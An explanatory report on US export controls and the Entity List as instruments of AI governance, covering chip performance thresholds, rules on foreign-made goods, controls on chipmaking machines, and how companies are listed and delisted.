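# Export controls and entity lists as instruments of AI governance

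## What are export controls and entity lists, and why are they used on AI?

An export control is a legal rule that requires a government licence to send an item abroad or supply it to certain people. States have long had such rules for weapons and for goods with both civil and military uses. The United States has controlled semiconductors for decades, but from 2018 it applied its controls much more aggressively, first to the machines that make advanced chips, then to the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI), and in 2026 to rented computing power and AI models themselves. An entity list names foreign buyers, including companies, institutes and individuals. Anyone who wants to supply them needs a licence, which the government usually refuses.

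In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls on goods with both civil and military uses. Its rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act lets BIS list foreign persons and end uses that the government judges a threat to national security and foreign policy. It also lets BIS change its rules without prior notice or public comment, a power BIS invoked in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), so an order that a company took in good faith last month can need a licence today.

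### Three ways to trigger a licence requirement

Most trade needs no licence. BIS's *General Prohibitions*, the part of the EAR that sets out ten kinds of forbidden conduct, opens by allowing a person to trade without a licence "unless the regulations affirmatively state such a requirement". *Introduction to the Commerce Department Export Controls*, a brochure for exporters, describes the share of American exports that need a licence as relatively small. Exporters must work out for themselves whether a sale needs one, based on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what that person will do with it.

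A licence requirement can apply to the item being exported. BIS numbers each entry on its Commerce Control List and publishes a chart showing which entries need a licence for which countries. For example, a firm in Oregon can usually send a thermal-imaging camera with a fast, sharp sensor to a customer in Canada without a licence. It needs one to send the same camera to China, whether the customer is an army unit or a wildlife photographer.

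A licence requirement can also depend on how the buyer will use the item. A seller can export an ordinary industrial pump that is not on the control list to a dairy almost anywhere without a licence. The seller needs a licence for the same pump if it knows that the buyer will install it in a missile plant in a country of concern, because BIS prohibits unlicensed exports for defined nuclear, missile, chemical-weapon and biological-weapon activities. The requirement depends largely on what the seller knows, so BIS publishes "red flags", warning signs that a careful seller ought to notice.

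Finally, a licence requirement can depend on the recipient. Nothing about printer paper itself requires a licence, but an American supplier still needs one to ship it to a company whose Entity List entry covers everything subject to the EAR. BIS (2020) warns exporters that even low-technology consumer goods may require a licence when the buyer is a party of concern.

The AI controls combine all of these, so a buyer who avoids one trigger may well face another. BIS announced its main chip rules on 7 October 2022 in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The rules put certain high-performance chips on the control list, required a licence for items bound for Chinese supercomputers or chip production, and widened the range of foreign-made goods that 28 Chinese parties already on the Entity List could not obtain without a licence.

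Exporters subject to a licence requirement can still ship if BIS approves their application. BIS decides applications under a stated policy, which often matters more than the requirement itself. Under the 2022 rules, an application to supply an advanced chip factory in China faces a presumption of denial if a Chinese company owns the factory, while BIS decides case by case if a multinational owns it.

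US export controls also apply outside the United States. They cover re-exports from one foreign country to another, some transfers within a foreign country, and foreign products with more than a minimal share of controlled American content. The foreign direct product rule extends them to goods that foreign firms make with US technology, software or equipment. If the controls didn't apply abroad, they would do little to restrict AI chips, since factories in Taiwan make most of the best ones.

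### Why chips are the point of control

AI developers need ideas, data, engineers and computing power ("compute"). Of these, only compute comes as a physical product. Chips are easier to restrict than algorithms because manufacturers sell and ship them to buyers, whereas a researcher can publish an algorithm worldwide in an afternoon.

Developers also need thousands of specialised chips working together to train a large model, and more chips afterwards to answer users' requests. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) attributes the shift of US export controls towards AI in October 2022 to officials' interest in "scaling laws", the observation that models improve as developers use more computation to train them. If the pattern held, a country without the chips would eventually lack the best models.

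The supply chain for these chips depends on a few companies. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of them and has held more than 85 per cent of the market. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates Nvidia's designs. Printing the finest patterns on silicon requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds. Each machine costs over $100 million, and only a handful of firms have acquired one.

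Memory is another chokepoint. A fast processor sits idle if data reach it slowly, so manufacturers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside it. *Where the Chips Fall*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, puts the speed of modern HBM at 3.35 terabytes a second, compared with 25 gigabytes for traditional memory. Three firms shared the HBM market in 2023: SK Hynix (53 per cent) and Samsung (38 per cent), both of South Korea, and the American company Micron (9 per cent). The CSIS guide also lists the leading firms in chip-design software (Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA) and makers of other factory equipment, such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron. Nearly all of these companies are based in the United States or in places that depend on it for their defence. The US government therefore has to command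 or persuade perhaps a dozen firms and a few governments, whereas controlling ordinary electronics would mean policing thousands of sellers.

The United States has also tried to control chips whose supply was less concentrated. CSIS's *The End of Export Controls* recounts that in the early 2000s it tried to restrict China's access to high-performance computer processors, and Commerce officials talked of keeping China "two generations behind". But manufacturers made billions of chips, and buyers could substitute older ones for newer ones. One result was that China tried harder to build its own industry. AI processors are scarcer and come from fewer manufacturers, which is the argument for expecting a better result. Substitution is still possible, however. *Where the Chips Fall* finds that when BIS wrote the 2022 rules, it underestimated how far developers could get with large quantities of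 weaker chips, and BIS lowered its performance threshold a year later.

### Weaponised interdependence

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) offers a theory of how such a chain gives power to whoever governs its narrow points. It starts from the finding that large networks tend to develop hubs if left alone. Newcomers prefer to connect to members who already have many connections, services become more valuable as more people use them, and the firms at the centre learn faster than the rest. Once a hub exists, it is hard to leave, because a rival must persuade many users to move at the same time. Businesses build hubs for efficiency, not statecraft, but a government with authority over a hub gains leverage from it.

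Farrell and Newman distinguish two ways a state can exploit a network hub. With the "chokepoint effect", it denies others access to the hub or penalises them for using it. With the "panopticon effect", it watches what passes through. Both require legal or physical jurisdiction over the hub, and domestic institutions that allow the government to give it orders. In their case study of financial messaging, where banks worldwide rely on the Belgian-based service SWIFT, the United States and its allies could both monitor messages and cut off access, so long as they agreed. In their case study of the internet, the United States could monitor traffic without its allies' consent, but it had no domestic institutions for demanding that companies shut other states out.

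Farrell and Newman mention supply chains only in passing, but their theory extends naturally to chips. Refusing a licence is the plainest example of the chokepoint effect. The panopticon effect is less obvious, and comes from the sales records that exporters must keep and the reports they must increasingly file. BIS's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (19 November 2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to five countries with a high risk of diversion, but waives this requirement for American-headquartered companies if they file reports. BIS thus learns where much of the world's compute is going.

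The theory also indicates where the American position is weak. The hubs of the chip supply chain lie in several jurisdictions, so the United States needed the Dutch government's cooperation to stop the sale of an EUV machine to China. Cutting off chip sales also has a less immediate effect than cutting a bank off from SWIFT, because data centres keep the chips they already have, and Chinese firms stockpiled heavily while they could.

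Other states have hubs too. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the condition as one in which an actor exploits its place in a network "to gain a bargaining advantage over others", which describes China's place in rare earths as well as America's in chips. China refines roughly 90 per cent of these metals, which carmakers and arms manufacturers need for magnets. CFR's *Weaponizing Interdependence* describes how China responded to American tariffs in 2025 with controls on rare earths that threatened to shut down the US car industry, and the United States made concessions. Foreign Affairs' *The Weaponized World Economy* treats that summer's deal as the moment when the United States began to learn what it is like to have its own methods used against it. Scholars disagree about how valuable the American advantage was to begin with. *Hard Then, Harder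 Now* (2025) examines whether the American controls are as potent as their advocates claim and whether the debate has left out some of their costs.

### What the controls are for

Officials have given at least four reasons for controlling AI technology, sometimes in the same document. Distinguishing them matters because the same result can count as a success under one and a failure under another.

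When BIS announced the October 2022 rules, it gave military denial as the main purpose. It wrote that China used advanced chips and supercomputers to produce weapons of mass destruction, speed up military decisions and improve autonomous military systems. On this view, the policy has not failed if a Chinese company builds an excellent shopping assistant, because the aim is to limit what reaches the armed forces. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, or FDD (2025), a think tank that supports the controls, takes this line and sets a modest standard of success, which is to slow and degrade China's progress rather than erase it. But the same chips work equally well for shopping assistants and for the army, so officials who want to deny them to the military end up restricting civilian uses too.

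Keeping a lead is a larger ambition. Three weeks before those rules, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, dropped the old "sliding scale", under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). For advanced logic and memory chips, he argued, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". That goal sets no point at which the lead is large enough. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* takes up an argument that Sullivan himself made with Tal Feldman in January 2026, that the right chip policy depends largely on whether AI progress will accelerate towards superintelligence or level off. A one-year lead might be decisive if progress accelerates, but hardly worth the lost sales if it levels off.

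Export controls are also meant to prevent people from misusing AI. In 2022 BIS cited China's surveillance of its own citizens. In the November 2026 rule, BIS names cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and "weaponized disinformation" alongside weapons development. It exempts the commercial recommender systems of online shops and social media companies on the ground that they do not pose the same threat. The rule hardly mentions "AI" because, by executive order, the government now writes "Super Intelligence", or "SI". Success in preventing misuse is hard to measure because nobody can count the attacks that never happened.

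In 2025, US officials openly described an export control as a bargaining tool. That April the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier rules, citing the risk that it would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement was to last "for the indefinite future", but it lasted about three months. Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as calling the control "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London", where that spring's trade talks were held. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Lutnick China Export Controls on Table in Stockholm* (2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described an offer to lift the H20 controls if China loosened its restrictions on rare earth magnets. Bessent had denied any quid pro quo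 a month before, and he also argued that the sale did no harm because Huawei already had an equivalent chip.

A control of this kind succeeds when the government gives it up in exchange for something. That is hard to reconcile with the other three purposes. If the H20 was dangerous in a Chinese supercomputer in April, a supply of magnets did not make it less dangerous in July. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, said allies would also wonder why they should restrict their own sales to China when the United States was prepared to trade its restrictions away. Under a later arrangement, Nvidia and its competitor AMD would pay the government 15 per cent of their China sales in exchange for licences. Gordon (2025), in *U.S.-China chip war*, quotes the political scientist Jennifer Lind, who called this arrangement "ruinous for a functioning export control regime".

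### Timeline

- 2018–2019: The United States presses the Netherlands to keep ASML's EUV machines from SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and the Dutch government blocks a sale that, by AI Frontiers' account, would have given China its first machine in 2019.
- 2019: The United States imposes export controls on the Chinese technology company Huawei, a year after the controls on the telecoms firm ZTE that CSIS's *Chip Race China Gives Huawei Steering Wheel* dates to April 2018.
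- 7 October 2022: BIS restricts China's access to advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment.
- October 2023: BIS lowers the performance threshold for chips and extends restrictions to 43 more countries, by CSIS's count.
- December 2024: BIS restricts sales of high-bandwidth memory to China and adds 140 companies to the Entity List.
- January 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, with a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips; in May it announces that it will rescind the rule.
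- April–August 2025: The United States blocks sales of Nvidia's H20 to China, then agrees to license them for a 15 per cent share of the revenue.
- September 2025: BIS extends its controls to affiliates of certain listed companies; it suspends the rule in November 2025 and later prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.
- 12 June 2026: The Commerce Department uses export controls to make Anthropic, an American AI developer, withdraw its two most advanced models, which return on 1 July.
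- 19 November 2026: A BIS rule on remote access to advanced chips takes effect, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms; it also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

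## How do the rules on chips and chipmaking machines work?

Suppose a distributor in Taiwan receives an order for 500 Nvidia H100 chips from a company in Malaysia that is building a data centre. Before shipping, the distributor has to work out whether it needs a licence.

The other rules depend on how a product is classified on the Commerce Control List. Chips above certain performance limits fall under 3A090. Computers and circuit boards containing such chips fall under 4A090, so an H100 is still controlled after an assembler builds it into a server. Some products already fall under another entry, often because they encrypt data. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) added a ".z" paragraph to nine such entries to cover products that also exceed the AI performance limits.

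The distributor then looks at the destination. The October 2022 rules required a licence for China and Macau. A year later BIS extended the requirement to three groups of countries, known as D:1, D:4 and D:5, except for countries that also belong to its groups of close partners. The most important group here is D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. In November 2026 BIS added Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, so the distributor now needs a licence for its Malaysian order.

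The destination of an order from Germany would not trigger the licence requirement, but the buyer might. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains that the requirement also covers any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. An order from the Frankfurt subsidiary of a Beijing company therefore needs a licence, while one from a German firm in the same city does not. The end use can also trigger the requirement, as with chips for a Chinese supercomputer.

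If the distributor applies for a license, BIS follows its review policy. Under the 2023 rule, BIS applied a presumption of approval to most applications for countries outside D:5 and a presumption of denial to those for D:5 countries and Macau. It has since made an exception for chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, the H100's successor. The policy in the Federal Register (2026) lets BIS license these chips for China on certain conditions. One is that the seller may ship to China and Macau no more than half the volume of the same product that it ships to customers in the United States.

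BIS has written exceptions that allow some sales to go ahead without the licence they would otherwise need. The Advanced Compute Manufacturing exception lets private companies outside the D:5 countries receive controlled chips to develop or produce such items, provided they have no D:5 parent. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept this exception in November 2026. So a Malaysian factory that assembles servers may be able to receive chips that a Malaysian data centre cannot.

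Exporters complained from the start that the rules were too complex. One of the 43 public comments that BIS answered in 2023 argued that only a small group of specialists could understand the rules, and that other firms would "over-comply" by refusing lawful sales. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculation in 3A090.

### Measuring a chip

BIS measures a chip's speed by its total processing performance, or TPP:

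TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can theoretically perform each second. The formula includes a 2 because each operation consists of a multiplication and an addition. Manufacturers usually count these separately when they advertise a chip's speed, so the advertised figure already includes the 2 and only needs to be multiplied by the bit length, the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. If the chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The calculation excludes advertised figures that assume "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros in the data.

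Nvidia rates the A100, its leading chip of 2020, at 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992. The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same (624 × 8 = 4,992). Multiplying by the bit length stops a manufacturer from making a chip look faster or slower by quoting its speed on shorter or longer numbers.

The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's die, the piece of silicon that holds its circuits.

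| Chip | Trillion operations a second | Bit length | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 16 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.45 |
| H20 | 296 | 8 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.91 |

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) independently calculate in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that Nvidia's B300 has 23.6 times the TPP of the H20 and 3.54 times that of the H200. These figures imply that the H200 is about 6.7 times as fast as the H20. The H200 has the same processing speed as the H100, so this matches the table's figure for the H100.

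The thresholds in force sort chips into two tiers:

- **3A090.a** covers a chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.
- **3A090.b** covers a chip with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

The A100 and H100 are both in the upper tier. The H20 is in neither tier, because its TPP is 32 points below the 2,400 limit and its density is 2.91, below the 3.2 at which the rules would cover a chip with that TPP.

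BIS needs both measures because a limit on TPP alone would be easy to avoid. A designer could split an H100 into four smaller chips, each with a TPP of 3,958, and sell them to a customer who reconnects them. All four would be below the 4,800 TPP limit, but 3A090.a would still cover them because they would keep the H100's density of 19.45.

The density limits also leave little room for an uncontrolled chip with a higher TPP than the H20. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more avoids control only if its density is below 1.6, which requires a die area of more than 1,500 square millimetres. Lithography machines cannot print a single die much larger than about 850 square millimetres. A designer could join two large dies, but would pay for twice the silicon and gain very little speed. A data-centre chip on a single die is therefore effectively limited to a TPP of 2,400, and the H20 reaches almost 99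 per cent of that.

The 3A090.a requirement exempts less powerful chips that the maker neither designs nor markets for data centres, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff in *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*. A gaming graphics card with a TPP below 4,800 can therefore have a performance density that would put a data-centre chip under control.

### How each limit shaped the next chip

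The October 2022 rule, which had no density test, covered chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second condition targeted training, during which chips must constantly share results. The A100 met both conditions, with a connection speed of exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

The rule restricted only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia needed to change only one. It slowed the connections between chips and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the processors in these chips as basically identical to those in the A100 and H100, although Nvidia also cut the H800's performance on 64-bit numbers, which matter more for scientific simulation than for AI. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly trained on a few thousand H800s, and its engineers rearranged the work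 among the chips to make up for the slower connections.

BIS concluded that such chips offered what it later called "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models (*Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, 2025). In October 2023 it dropped the connection limit and added a measure of performance density, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. Nvidia then made the H20 by reducing the processing speed of the H100's die by 85 per cent.

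However, the new limits did not cover memory. The H20's memory can deliver about 4 terabytes of data a second, more than the H100's 3.35. Running a finished model depends more on memory speed than training does, so the H20 was good for running models even though it was poor for training them. The April 2025 licence requirement restricted the H20 without changing the thresholds.

In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) created a third category, 3A090.c, for high-bandwidth memory. It covers stacks that deliver more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that this generally permits the older HBM2 standard and restricts HBM2e and everything after it. If a manufacturer has already packaged a stack with a processor, 3A090.c does not apply, and BIS judges the combined product by the processor's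 TPP and density. The rule denies this memory to Chinese companies that want to build their own AI chips, but it did not stop Nvidia from selling the H20 with fast memory attached.

Any fixed limit encourages manufacturers to design chips that fall just within it. Customers pay for performance, so a manufacturer that cannot sell its best chip will sell the fastest one the rule allows. Regulators can choose a measure closer to what AI developers need, as BIS did in 2023, but they have to publish it so that exporters can obey it, and chip designers can then design to the new limit.

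Fixed limits also become outdated as chips improve. Del Sozzo and colleagues examined 102 Nvidia data-centre chips and found that performance on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years, which makes new chips about seven times as fast after four years. In October 2022, the limit of 4,800 was just below the TPP of a two-year-old chip. The 2025 B300 has a TPP of roughly 56,000, nearly twelve times the limit.

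Whether a frozen limit is a defect depends on the purpose of the control. It helps officials who want the largest possible lead, because the gap between what Americans and Chinese can buy widens every year without a new rule. But the limit also catches more and more ordinary products, which gives manufacturers more lost sales to complain about. It becomes pointless once Chinese firms can make chips above the limit themselves. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the Huawei Ascend 910C, a Chinese AI chip, as only marginally weaker than the H200. They calculate that permission to export the H200 cut the gap between the best American chip and the best exportable one from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. Both figures compare theoretical peak speeds and assume that buyers have no other suppliers and that nobody evades the rules.

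### Chips made outside the United States

Suppose a London start-up designs an AI chip, TSMC makes it in Taiwan, and a company in Shenzhen wants to buy it. No American firm takes part in the sale, but the foreign direct product rule can still make the chip subject to US export controls.

The first step is to check whether the chip's performance puts it in 3A090. If it does, the chip is the kind of product the rule covers.

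The second step is to ask how TSMC made the chip. The rule applies if the chip is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant with a major component that is itself such a product. An American machine that is essential to the production line is enough, even if TSMC bought it years ago. BIS wrote in 2025 that producing advanced chips requires US technology, software and tools, so almost any chip covered by 3A090 will meet this test.

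The third step is the destination. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* set out a two-part test for advanced computing products, with one part for the product and one for its destination, and an item must meet both. The rule also made the destination part apply worldwide. BIS kept this part when it rescinded the rest of the rule in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster notes.

The chip is now "subject to the EAR", which means only that American rules apply to it. The seller must still answer the same questions as the distributor with the H100s. A sale to a British-owned data centre in London would normally need no licence, but the sale to Shenzhen needs one, and BIS would probably refuse it.

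The de minimis rule is an older way of controlling foreign goods, based on their contents instead of how they were made. A foreign product becomes subject to the EAR if American parts that would need a licence for the product's destination make up more than a certain share of its value, usually 25 per cent, but 10 per cent for a few countries such as Iran and North Korea. A $10 million Japanese machine going to China is therefore free of US control under this rule if it contains $2 million of controlled American parts, but not if it contains $3 million.

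For the most sensitive goods, BIS sets the share at zero, so a single controlled American part brings the whole product under US rules. It has done this for certain lithography machines bound for advanced chip production, unless the exporting country has its own control. The November 2026 rule does the same for chips going to data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale.

### What a chip factory must find out

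Foundries, which make chips that other companies design, have trouble applying these rules because they may not know how fast a chip will be. The customer supplies the design, and the contract may forbid the foundry to study it. A customer can also have the foundry make pieces that are unremarkable on their own, then pay another company to package them into a powerful chip. TSMC has also made chips for companies that turned out to be fronts for Huawei.

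In 2023 BIS gave foundries a warning sign to look for, which was a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. It then found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limits in 3A090. In January 2025 it therefore reversed the burden of proof. BIS now presumes that any logic chip made with the "16/14 nanometre" process or a finer one is a 3A090.a chip for data centres. That covers the processors in ordinary phones as well as AI chips, so the 2025 rule provided three ways to overcome the presumption:

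- The chip comes from an approved or authorised designer. BIS first approved 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple and Qualcomm.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company that BIS has approved confirms the same thing.

For comparison, the A100 has about 54 billion transistors. If the product has no high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for chips shipped in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. BIS scheduled these increases to allow for improvements in chips, which it did not do in 3A090.

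Authorised designers are firms based in Taiwan or certain allied countries that agree to give the foundry information about themselves, which the foundry passes on to BIS. Their status is temporary. BIS (2026) extended their deadline to apply for full approval to 31 December 2026, after which an applicant remains authorised for only 180 days.

The November 2026 rule took the two transistor-counting options away from many designers. The change affects firms located in, or with an ultimate parent in, the D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries or the five newly added ones, according to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a report in a South Korean trade newspaper (이, 2026). It is meant to stop Chinese businesses from setting up a front company in Southeast Asia, splitting a design into pieces below the transistor limit, and ordering them from Korean or Taiwanese foundries.

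The burden falls on small designers without approved status, who were the main users of these options. A Singaporean start-up with a phone chip of 5 billion transistors could previously rely on its packaging company's count. Now it must get BIS's approval, or its foundry needs a licence to send it the finished chips. 이 expects South Korea's foundry and packaging businesses to suffer too, since six of the 24 approved packaging companies are Korean.

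### Machines and the people who run them

The controls on chipmaking machines are meant to stop China from making the chips it cannot buy. BIS lists the machines mainly under 3B001, 3B002, 3B993 and 3B994, and describes each by what it can do.

The lithography entry is the clearest example. 3B001 covers any machine of this type that uses light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, which includes every EUV machine. For older machines that use 193-nanometre light, BIS calculates the smallest feature they can print:

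Smallest feature = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The best conventional lenses reach about 0.93, which gives a result of 52 nanometres. Putting water between the lens and the silicon raises the aperture to 1.35 and lowers the result to 36 nanometres. The limit is 45 nanometres, so the control covers these "immersion" machines but not dry ones.

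BIS then divides the immersion machines by overlay, or how accurately they can print one pattern on top of another. Overlay matters because a factory without EUV has to build its finest features from several exposures. Machines accurate to 1.5 nanometres or better fall under 3B001, and those between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres fall under 3B993. 3B993 also covers upgrades that increase the number of silicon wafers a controlled lithography machine can process per hour by more than 1 per cent.

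Other entries cover machines that deposit thin layers of metal, etch them away, clean the wafer or inspect it for defects. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*, the December 2024 rule added eight classification numbers and two foreign direct product rules. The new direct product rules extend US control to more foreign-made machines, but exempt countries such as the Netherlands and Japan that run their own controls.

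A Chinese factory could still assemble a production line from machines below these limits, so BIS also restricts the end use. A supplier needs a licence for items subject to the EAR, including many that are otherwise unrestricted, if it knows that they will help to make "advanced-node" chips in China. Defining those chips has proved difficult. For ordinary memory chips, BIS originally used an industry label, "18 nanometre half-pitch". In December 2024 it replaced the label with measurements from an industry roadmap. A month later it found that the roadmap described a theoretical model, and that chips in production had larger cells than the model predicted. BIS raised the limit on cell area from 0.0019 to 0.0026 square micrometres, which extended the rule to factories that the earlier figure had missed.

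The last part of the system applies to "US persons", meaning American citizens and permanent residents, wherever they live, and companies organised under American law. They may not support the production of advanced-node chips in China without a licence, even when the goods involved are not subject to the EAR. For example, an American engineer would need a licence to repair a Japanese machine used to make advanced-node chips in Shanghai, even if the machine had no American parts and was itself outside BIS's reach.

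### Is it better to control machines or chips?

Controls on chipmaking machines are easier to enforce than controls on chips. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* notes that the machines are made in small lots and are heavy and difficult to transport, install and maintain. Chips are made by the million and fit in a suitcase. A smuggled chip also works as well as a legal one, while a stolen machine is of limited use without engineers and spare parts from its maker. Each machine also matters more than each chip, because a lithography machine can print chips for many years.

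The two controls also take effect at different speeds. A ban on chip sales starts to limit an AI developer as soon as it needs more computing power than its existing chips can supply. Those chips keep working, but newer ones soon outperform them. If performance doubles every 1.43 years, a chip released five years later is about eleven times as fast.

A ban on machines works more slowly than a ban on chips. Machines already in Chinese factories continue to run, and chipmakers can stockpile more if they have warning. BIS justified acting quickly in 2022 partly by arguing that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key machines and parts for future supercomputers. On its own, even a machine ban with no warning would have made little difference to Chinese AI developers that year, because they could still have bought chips from Nvidia. A machine ban matters to these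 developers only when they have to rely on Chinese-made chips.

That is also why neither control is very effective alone. If the United States banned only chips, Chinese chipmakers would have a market without foreign competition and could still buy the equipment to supply it. A ban on machines alone would barely affect Chinese developers, who could keep buying American chips. Figures cited by Del Sozzo and colleagues suggest that manufacturing is now the tighter constraint on China. Huawei's best chip comes close to the H200, but the production capacity of companies like Huawei was only 5.3 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025, and forecasters expected it to fall to 2.2 per cent by 2027. These are estimates, and they don't separate the effect of the machine controls from that of the memory controls.

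Opponents of relying on machine controls argue that they give China a strong reason to build its own equipment. Britain banned exports of textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, but American and European manufacturers acquired the technology anyway. CSIS considers the chip controls "at best a short-term palliative" and argues that they have driven China to make an all-out effort at self-sufficiency. It adds that American and allied companies lose the revenue that pays for their research. A chip ban is also easier to reverse than a machine ban. Nvidia can resume deliveries within months, but a Chinese factory that has spent years learning to use a domestic supplier's machines may never go back to American ones.

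## How do entity lists work, and what do they do to the firms on them?

The Entity List applies to named buyers, wherever they are, whereas the rules on chips and chipmaking machines mostly apply to whole countries. For most listed buyers, it covers everything subject to the EAR. According to BIS's *Entity List* page, the agency first published the list in February 1997 to tell exporters which buyers might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) later widened the grounds for listing and gave listed parties an explicit right to ask for removal. The grounds now include anything contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, so the list can include an Iranian arms buyer, a Chinese police bureau and an AI laboratory.

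### How a company gets on the list

The End-User Review Committee, made up of officials from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and from the Treasury where appropriate, decides which companies go on the list. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* sets out the procedure. Any member agency can propose a company. The chair, who comes from Commerce, circulates the proposal, and the committee must vote within 30 days unless all members agree to wait. A majority is enough to add a company. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to two higher interagency bodies and then to the President.

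The standard of evidence is fairly low. Under BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements*, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that a party has acted against US interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. The committee can list a company that has broken no law and is not at fault, for example because its government keeps preventing American officials from inspecting it. It cannot use this section to list a US person, including an American subsidiary of a Chinese company.

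The company gets no hearing beforehand and usually learns of its listing when the public does, because a warning would give it time to stock up. As a result, it can dispute the facts only after its suppliers have stopped shipping.

A vote to list a company does not guarantee that BIS will publish the listing. The procedure sets a deadline for the vote but not for publication. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the committee approved listing the AI developer DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies in 2025. The Trump administration held the listings back to avoid friction with Beijing.

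### What listing forbids

A supplier needs a licence if the listed company is the buyer, intermediate recipient, final recipient or end user in the transaction. For example, a firm needs one to send a server to an unlisted university through a listed freight company. Almost none of the usual licence exceptions apply. Each entry states how BIS will review applications, and BIS describes the usual policy as a presumption of denial.

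Listing does not freeze a company's assets, and Americans can still buy from it or lend it money unless another rule prevents this. The company can also keep using software that anyone may download, because the EAR generally do not cover published code. After Huawei was listed, its phones lost Google's app store, but it could still use the open-source version of Android.

An ordinary listing also leaves out many foreign-made products, because it covers only items subject to the EAR. BIS closes this gap for selected companies by adding a footnote to their entries, which extends the foreign direct product rule to goods those companies would receive.

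| Footnote | Who has it | Foreign-made goods it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Huawei and its affiliates | Goods made with specified US technology, software or equipment |
| 3 | Military buyers linked to Russia's war | Goods covered by the separate rules on Russia |
| 4 | Companies tied to supercomputers and advanced chips | Goods made with specified US technology, software or equipment |
| 5 | Companies tied to advanced chipmaking | Chipmaking machines, with exemptions for some allied countries |

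Footnote 4 is stricter than footnote 1. Under footnote 1, a foreign supplier to Huawei may use licence exceptions if it meets their terms, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews applications case by case for goods that support telecoms equipment below the 5G level. Section 744.11 offers no licence exceptions for footnote 4 companies. In September 2025 BIS applied footnote 4 to Sino IC Technology, among others, for involvement in producing high-performance chips, including chips for AI.

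### How a company gets off

A listed company can ask the committee in writing to remove it. BIS estimates that preparing such a request takes 15 hours. The company has to show that it has stopped the conduct that led to its listing and is unlikely to resume it, or that it no longer poses a significant risk. The committee must agree unanimously, so any one department can block a removal. Departments that favor removal can take the case to the higher bodies, but the company cannot, and it has no right to appeal the final decision within the export control system.

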